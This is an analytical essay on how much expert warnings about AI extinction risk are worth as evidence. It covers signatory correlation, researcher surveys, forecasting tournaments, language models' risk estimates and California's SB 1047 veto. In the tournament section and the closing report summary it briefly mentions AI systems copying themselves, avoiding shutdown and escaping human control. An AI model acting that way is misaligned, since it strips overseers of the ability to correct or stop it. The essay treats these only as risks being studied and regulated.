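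The two motives would matter if the leaders later fell silent, even if neither kind of signatory had learned anything new about AI. Someone who had been waiting for permission to voice concern might go quiet too, while remaining just as worried. Someone who had signed because she trusted Hinton's judgment might lower her estimate of the risk.

The short text brought in more signatories but left out detail. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which risks were most serious and what to do about them. Cristianini objected that the statement did not describe any way extinction could happen. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a roboticist at the University of Surrey, read it as mainly about people misusing existing AI.

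The signatories of the one-sentence statement also gave very different probabilities of catastrophe. The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes several from 2023. Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. Hendrycks put it above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots with human ratings, gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly ruins its future in that time. Campaigners against building superintelligent AI wrote the website and chose whom to quote, so the figures can't be used to estimate the average signatory's view.

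### How many judgements is a long list worth?

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published a way to calculate the effective number of signals in 1985. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity and are equally reliable. Each person's error has variance σ², a measure of how far off they typically are. The errors of any two people have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all n estimates then has an error variance of

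σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For m fully independent people, it would be σ²/m. The group is therefore worth as much as m independent people when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. If r is 0.05, the signatories can't count as more than 20 independent ones, however many there are. The table gives the effective number for three group sizes.

| Correlation r | 30 people | 300 people | 50,000 people | Ceiling |
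|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 75 | 99.8 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The May statement, with its 350 signatories, belongs near the middle column. They count as about 19 independent judges at r = 0.05, but only about 3 at r = 0.3. The pause letter had over 50,000 signatures within two months by Struckman and Kupiec's count, although the Future of Life Institute's own page shows 31,810. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because at r = 0.3, going from 30 people to 50,000 adds only about a quarter of one independent judgement, while one new person whose errors were unrelated to everyone else's would add a whole one.

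The correlation r in the formula is between people's errors, not their answers. If a bridge is visibly collapsing, a hundred engineers will all say so, and each may have good independent grounds. Measuring r would require a long series of similar questions with known answers, to show how often the same experts were wrong together. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe, so any value of r for the 2023 signatories is an assumption.

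It is possible to say what each assumption would mean. Suppose that every estimate contains one error that the whole field shares, for example because everyone overrates GPT-4, plus another error that is personal. Then r is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. The personal part shows up as disagreement, and AI researchers disagree a great deal. In a 2023 survey, their estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that much disagreement, r is about 0.05 if the shared error is typically around 5 percentage points, and about 0.3 if it is typically around 15. (The calculation is rough, because probabilities cannot fall below zero and the survey covered researchers in general.)

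A shared error of 15 points seems plausible for a technology that had surprised nearly all of these people within the previous six months. They had tried the same models, many had read the same books, and several knew each other well. But Barto's reasons came from decades of work on reinforcement learning, and Hinton's came partly from a research project on analog hardware. LeCun had seen the same progress as the other two Turing Award winners and came to the opposite conclusion about the danger. This evidence shows that the 350 signatures can't be counted as 350 separate judgements, but not whether they should count as 3 or 19.

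The concern can be strong even if the effective number of independent judges is small, because three with good reasons would be enough to justify a warning about extinction.

The formula also assumes that people are counted whatever their answer, which is not true of a list that omits everyone who declined.

### When agreement hides a shared error

People who share an error are wrong in the same direction, so the error doesn't show up as disagreement. A group can therefore look precise because its members are not independent.

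Language models are an extreme example, because they learn from enormous collections of text that overlap heavily from one company to another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

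The models' answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If all 241 were independent, their average would typically be off by only 0.3 points. If the texts they learned from gave them a shared error of about 14 points, their answers would be just as close together, but the correlation between their errors, r, would be about 0.9, and the 241 models would be equivalent to 1.1 independent judgements.

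The models seem to repeat what people have written. In all, 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Estimates also varied less among the newer models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for those released from March 2026 onward and 5.5 for the older ones, while the typical estimate stayed about the same. This may be because newer models have learned from more of the same texts, including published estimates of this probability. But repetition cannot easily explain why the typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which are usually the most capable.

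Chatbots could also make people's opinions less independent. If someone asks three chatbots about the risk from AI and gets "about 10%" each time, the answers probably reflect the same opinion, which came partly from the researchers whose views she may think she is checking.

### Hinton's two figures

Experts can hide their disagreement by being modest. In public, Hinton usually puts the probability of AI taking over or wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, which he called "just a wild guess" in remarks reported by TechSpot. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* records that in 2024 he said he actually thinks the risk is more than 50 percent.

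Hinton explained the difference in the same 2024 conversation. He doesn't usually give the higher figure because other people think the risk is lower, and 10 to 20% takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. So he does lower his public figure in deference to colleagues. If those colleagues averaged 5% and his own figure were 50%, a public figure of 15% would give his own judgement a weight of about 22% and theirs 78%.

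Moving an estimate some way toward those of well-informed people who disagree is usually a sensible way to reach a best guess, but it makes public estimates less useful to everyone else. If one researcher privately thinks the risk is 50% and another thinks it is 10%, and both move to the average, an outsider hears two experts agree on 30%. The average hasn't changed, but the outsider can no longer see that one estimate was five times the other. Hinton's public figure already takes his colleagues' views into account, so anyone who averages it with theirs counts the colleagues twice.

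Listening to others has lowered Hinton's stated concern, whereas in the cascade that people worry about, it would have inflated it. Even if his own assessment of AI stayed the same, the figure he gives publicly could still fall if the people around him became less worried, or rise if they became more worried.

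## Whether researchers' own estimates rose in 2023

The people who warned in 2023 were a small part of the field. AI Impacts, a research group, anonymously surveyed a wider group of AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two open letters all came out between the surveys, so if they alarmed researchers in general, the second survey should show more concern than the first.

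Researchers' typical estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe stayed the same, even though they expected human-level AI 13 years sooner than before.

### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) surveyed authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts picked half of them at random, contacted about 4,271, and got 738 replies (17%). Almost all the questions came from a 2016 survey of authors at the same conferences.

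The 2023 survey was much bigger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports replies from 2,778 people, or 15% of the roughly 18,500 researchers contacted at working addresses, all of whom had published in six leading conferences and journals. The survey team promised anonymity and paid $50. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about extinction would have no special reason to take part. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as the full sample, so the extra conferences and journals do not explain the results.

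### The same question before and after

In both years, AI Impacts asked some respondents, in the same words, how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% both times, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Other respondents got a narrower version that covered the same outcome only if it came from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 a third group got a version limited to the next 100 years. Everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of these questions, only this last one goes back to 2016.

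| What the question asked about | 2016 median / mean | 2022 median / mean | 2023 median / mean | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | not asked | 5% / 15.7% | 5% / 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | not asked | 10% / 20.5% | 10% / 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% / 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effect of human-level AI | 5% / 9% | 5% / 14% | 5% / 9% | 38% |

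Researchers' estimates did not clearly rise on any of the three questions that AI Impacts asked in both 2022 and 2023, and they fell on the question with the most answers. On that question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But respondents in 2023 also put less probability on extremely good outcomes, so they had moved away from both extremes rather than simply becoming less worried.

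The survey could detect a change in opinion, because it detected one about when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts defined human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving moved only from 2061 to 2060, but by autumn 2023 it had moved to 2047. The date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey.

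Stated concern therefore rose far more than anonymous estimates did. The 2022 survey supports Hendrycks's claim that many researchers were already worried in private. AI Impacts contacted about half of the researchers who had published at two conferences, which suggests there were roughly 8,500 in all. If 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, about 4,000 people had a reason to sign a warning months before ChatGPT came out. That is more than ten times the number who signed the May statement, and some of those signatories were not researchers.

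Researchers had also come to care more about safety before 2023. In 2016, 49% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. That share rose to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

The results also make it less likely that there was a cascade in which researchers treated Hinton's and Bengio's warnings as strong evidence of danger. Their own estimates should then have risen, and on average they did not. Researchers also did not become much more respectful of public fears. Asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 59% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" in 2022, and 55% in 2023.

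### What a stable average can hide

Only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, and their answers varied widely. The standard error of the difference between the two years' means is about 1.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 4. Pooling the extinction question with the question about control narrows the range to about 3 points either way. Researchers' estimates could have risen modestly, but they could not have doubled unless the kind of people who chose to answer had changed.

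The median is even less sensitive to change, because people like round numbers and many answer exactly 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* defending the survey's methods, project lead Katja Grace considers the case where the least worried people dropped out or skipped the question as often as the completion figures allow. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. Having so many answers at 5% makes the median robust to missing answers, but it also means that a fair number of people could become more or less worried without changing it.

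The two surveys also asked different people, so they can't show whether some researchers became much more worried while others became less so. The standard deviation of answers was 22 points in 2022 and 23 in 2023, which gives no sign that the field split into two camps, but individuals could have changed their answers without changing the spread. Only a survey that asks the same people twice can rule this out. In 2022, AI Impacts went back to respondents from earlier surveys, but that was before GPT-4 was released.

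The averages provide even less information about the people who signed. Suppose 350 researchers, as many as signed the May statement, each raised their estimate by 20 points. The mean across the 18,500 people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 would rise by 0.4 points, far too little for the survey to detect. So the results are consistent with Bengio's account of changing his mind, but they show that most of his colleagues did not make a similar change in the same direction.

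A more basic problem with using these questions to measure the effect of GPT-4 is that researchers could come to expect human-level AI sooner without changing their answers. Bengio became more worried mainly because he thought it would arrive sooner. But the extinction question has no time limit, and the question about long-run effects asks people to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point. A researcher who moved her forecast from 2060 to 2047 would have no reason to change either answer, unless she thought people would have used the extra 13 years to prepare. The survey could therefore have missed a large increase in the risk researchers saw within their own lifetimes. The 100-year version would not have helped much even if AI Impacts had asked it in both years, since both dates fall well within a century.

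According to the survey, researchers did not, on average, come to think that AI was more likely to end in catastrophe eventually. Many may still have become more worried because the matter seemed more urgent, and that could be reason enough to sign a letter.

### How much the wording matters

Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Some of that variation makes sense, since people gave a lower probability to a catastrophe within 100 years than to one at any time.

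Other differences are logically inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high in both years. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, since different people answered each version, or that a specific scenario might seem more probable than a general one. The larger 2023 samples make noise unlikely, because the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error.

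People may also give higher probabilities when asked about a single outcome. In 2023, respondents' mean estimate was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment but 9% for "extremely bad" effects, which should include both. For the 9% figure, they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

Dates depend on wording too. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance to machines being able to take over all occupations until 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing. The 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when they named years and asked for probabilities. These effects are larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. They don't invalidate the shift, because AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings each time, but they are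 a good reason not to take 2047 literally.

The most extreme example comes from a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. Other respondents saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

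Grace doubts that researchers are equally suggestible. If they were, their 5% would mean almost nothing. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more chances to compare it with other rare events, also gave somewhat higher figures than the rest.

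Some inconsistency may come from ignorance rather than carelessness. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have one on three others. People could reasonably say one in six if asked how confident they are that a star will come up, counting only the star they know about, and four in six if asked whether a star could come up. Two researchers with the same evidence about AI could differ in the same way, so the wide spread of answers need not mean they have different evidence.

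### Objections to the survey

When the 2023 results came out, several researchers said the survey exaggerated the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected to having to assume that human-level AI will exist. He also doubted that most respondents had done any careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction.

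Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation, and suspected that people who answer such emails tend to be junior or eager to be heard. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

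Grace replied that what researchers think about extinction deserves at least one survey, and that she had written about the arguments against expecting it. Her later *FAQ* adds that about 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and the median estimate among people who had thought about it little or hardly at all was still 5%.

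That last result is good evidence that worried people didn't push up the median, but weaker evidence that they didn't push up the mean. If the 10.3% with a particular interest averaged 50%, for instance, everyone else would average about 12%, not 16%. The result also somewhat supports Dietterich's complaint. A person who can barely remember thinking about a subject has little evidence about it, and her 5% may just be a convenient way to say "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

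Mitchell was partly right about who responds. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted. But about the same share of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance (59%, compared with 58% of all respondents). People in industry were also underrepresented, though their median estimate was the same as academics'.

Most of these objections concern how high the estimates are, and matter less for whether they changed. If AI Impacts asks a leading question in the same words twice, the question should bias the answers equally both times. The comparison fails only if the bias changed, for example if sceptics had grown tired of the subject by late 2023 and stopped answering. The second survey would then overstate researchers' concern, and the true change would be a fall.

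### Months of paid argument

A small change in the average estimate might mean that researchers heard the arguments of 2023 and were not persuaded, or that they paid little attention to them. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested what happens when people with opposing views have to engage with each other.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament in which 169 people spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general. They deliberated in four stages and were rewarded for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

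The AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates barely converged. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

The institute then tried a more intensive version on AI alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 2024). The worried participants were experts suggested by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, while Hinton and others were issuing their warnings, the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their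 minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

Both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 only went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. (The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it was narrower than AI catastrophe as defined here.)

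The sceptics had little to do with even the small drop in the worried group's estimates. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4, and they thought people who see a danger are more likely to prevent it. Public warnings can therefore lower private estimates. The average in the AI Impacts survey might have hardly moved partly because this effect offset the worry caused by GPT-4 itself. Nobody has tested that explanation on the survey's respondents. If it is right, such people should become more worried when governments lose interest, which would help keep private estimates from falling.

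The groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their probabilities for a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction and a severe drop in human wellbeing, were fairly similar, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group reasoned from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived on their continents.

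Near-term evidence would do little to settle differences this deep. One of the best tests Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether an independent evaluator would report by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

Such stubbornness also occurs in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars outside AI who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said that it was complicated.

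Social influence could still affect these people. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. So a change of opinion spreading among peers could still move participants, even though months of argument from opponents barely did.

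### A single evening at Harvard

People who have thought less about AI are easier to persuade. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports identical anonymous polls taken before and after the event. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both.

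The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer twice, 33% went up and 7% went down. The median rose from 50% to 70%, mainly because people chose from seven ranges of probability and only a few had to change their answers to move the median into the next range.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand raised their estimates much more. Among the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who knew a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

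The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and half of them did not complete both polls. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody polled them again a month later. Their high starting point also can't be compared with the 5% median among researchers, because Kestin and Soares told them to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. The pattern across levels of knowledge is more useful, although the expert group was tiny. It suggests that a good argument can quickly change how worried the public is, and presumably a good argument for calm could make newcomers less worried, while people who already know the arguments are harder to persuade either way.

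### Stability and accuracy

People who hold a view through eight weeks of criticism are unlikely to abandon it because of one more sceptical article, but the view may still be wrong. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics', and both estimates had held up equally well under the other side's criticism. At least one of them must be far from what the evidence supports.

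Track records might show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

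Each of the four results alone favours the experts by odds of between 2 and 4 to 1. The results are not independent, because a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, explains most of each one. Multiplying the odds, which gives about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. The effective number of independent signals is probably much closer to one than to four.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do, so even strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better would not show that they were right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

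## 2024: the SB 1047 veto

In 2024 California legislators tried to turn the warnings of 2023 into law. They passed Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have made companies that build the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. One would expect such a veto if concern about AI catastrophe was shallow, but governors also veto bills for reasons unrelated to how well-founded a concern is.

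### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about a fifth as many operations. The bill also covered any model made by further training a covered one, if the further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

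Developers had to guard against "critical harms", which came in four types:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity.

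Harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill didn't mention extinction. The third type of harm would have included a catastrophe from loss of control, but also far smaller disasters.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted version before training the model. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit. They would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, and could not have punished employees who reported dangers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought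 enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that had just crossed the threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages.

Wiener's original version was stricter. It included what Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* calls a "positive safety determination", a developer's reasonable belief that a model did not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six rounds of amendments between May and August. The August changes relaxed the duty from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking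 "reasonable care", removed criminal penalties for lying to the state, and limited the penalties the state could seek before any harm occurred. They also replaced a planned regulator with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve updates to the computing threshold.

Opposition grew even as the bill got weaker. In May the Senate passed an earlier version 32 to 1, according to California Compute, a website about the state's AI policy. In late August the Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, and the Assembly vote was six short of that.

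### Supporters and opponents

Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. In an August letter with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation and noted that companies would assess their own risks and would not need a licence or anyone's permission to train a model. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement. This support therefore adds little independent evidence, since largely the same people were acting on judgements they had already published.

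A September letter from more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies was more informative, because some of them worked for companies that opposed the bill and so had something to lose by signing.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked for changes to the bill, including less power for the state to punish companies before any harm had occurred. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was not certain.

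Few prominent opponents denied the danger outright. LeCun did, calling existential risk an illusion that a handful of think tanks were promoting. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, came close, arguing that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable problems such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

Most of the others disputed the remedy:

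- OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate risks of this kind, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any specific provision.
- Meta, which lets anyone download its models, objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with them.
- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the rules would burden startups and discourage open models.
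- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose own startup had Andreessen Horowitz's backing, warned of harm to universities and open-source developers, partly because of the shutdown requirement.
- Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, asked Newsom for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed.

The final text addressed some of these objections. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that a developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a model on someone else's computer. The company would still have had to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't cause a critical harm, which is difficult once a model is freely available. A startup that never spent $100 million on training a model, or $10 million on adapting a covered one, would have had no duties as a developer, though it might have had fewer open models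 to build on.

Even business groups endorsed the goal of AI safety. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto while calling efforts to promote AI safety "critical". That may have been tactical, since a company that privately thinks the danger is imaginary has good reason to argue about liability and jurisdiction instead. Those arguments can also persuade a governor who is worried about the danger. The public record therefore probably understates how many opponents doubted the risk.

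### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the public could get a "false sense of security". In making this argument, he took the danger for granted and implied that the bill covered too little. He also identified a real gap, because the state could have updated the computing threshold each year but not the $100 million minimum. A cheap model trained from scratch would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. Supporters could answer that new capabilities usually appear first in the largest models, and that regulating those is better than regulating none.

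Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, without considering whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. That objection makes sense for a law on hiring discrimination, where the harm depends on how the system is used, but it is weaker for catastrophes. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if the company sells it as a homework tool. Wiener complained that Newsom was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

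Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. This part of his veto message is the most compatible with doubt about the danger. He wrote of "actual threats" and "demonstrable risks", and two weeks earlier, at a technology conference, he had contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones and said he could not solve for everything. He may have meant that forecasts should draw on tests of real systems, in which case he could accept the bill's premise and still want a better bill. But if he meant that regulation should wait until harm had occurred, he could not support any law to prevent extinction.

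Newsom himself ruled out the second reading. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act.

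In the message, Newsom therefore accepts the premise of catastrophic risk but rejects the bill's method. This doesn't show that he believed in a serious chance of extinction, since the bill's definition of catastrophe started at mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Nor does it prove that he was sincere, since a governor who thought the subject was overblown might have written much the same thing to avoid offending the bill's supporters. His later decisions are a better test. On the day of the veto, he also announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

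### What the veto is evidence of

An event is evidence for one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is.

Concern is hollow here if it rests mainly on a few early voices, and firm if it rests on many separate reasons or on strong shared evidence. To use illustrative numbers rather than estimates, if a veto had a 70% chance when concern was hollow and a 50% chance when it was firm, the likelihood ratio would be 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Someone who began with even odds would then, after the veto, see a 58% chance that the concern was hollow.

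If Newsom had signed, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.3/0.5, and the probability of hollow concern would have fallen to 37.5%. Either decision would have left a reasonable person quite unsure whether the concern was hollow. Raising that probability above 90% would take seven independent events as informative as the veto, all pointing the same way.

The result depends on how far apart the two probabilities are. At 90% and 30%, the same veto would raise the chance of hollow concern to 75%. But several pressures made a veto fairly likely even if the concern was firm, which narrows the gap.

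Lobbying was one factor in the veto. In *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, Gluck (2024) noted "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Companies tend to fight rules that would cost them money or expose them to lawsuits, whether or not the rules address a real danger, so their opposition is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

The distribution of costs and benefits also favoured a veto. Much of the cost would fall on California, which Newsom noted at the start of his message was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Protection against a global catastrophe would benefit everyone, and only about one person in 200 lives in California. Even a governor who was convinced of the danger would therefore count nearly all of the cost but very little of the benefit if he considered only his constituents' interests.

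Newsom was also under pressure from his own party, and would have needed a strong reason to sign the bill. Pelosi and other prominent Democrats had told him to leave the matter to Congress. He made the decision five weeks before a presidential election, and many people expected him to run for president himself one day.

If the veto counts as evidence of whether the concern was hollow, so do the votes that came before it. Suppose that the legislature had a 40% chance of passing such a bill if the concern was hollow and a 60% chance if it was firm, and that the figures for the veto apply once the bill had passed. The combined likelihood ratio is then 0.67 × 1.4, or 0.93, and the chance that the concern was hollow is 48%, slightly lower than before the legislature voted. People remember the veto because it decided the outcome, but it isn't necessarily stronger evidence than the 78 final votes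 in favour.

The veto is weak evidence about how much attention policymakers pay to AI catastrophe, and even weaker evidence about researchers' private estimates of the risk. Newsom had no special way of knowing those estimates, and his decision gave researchers little reason to change them.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom's advisers included Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. The working group they led published its final report in June 2025. It concluded that evidence had grown in the three months since its draft that AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction and escape human control. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also advised against relying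 on computing power alone to decide which models to regulate, echoing Newsom's first objection to SB 1047.

The report argued that governments need not see a harm before acting on it, since people could predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. One of SB 1047's best-known opponents helped lead the group behind the report, so this argument is good evidence that she had opposed the bill's remedy rather than the concern about catastrophe that motivated it.

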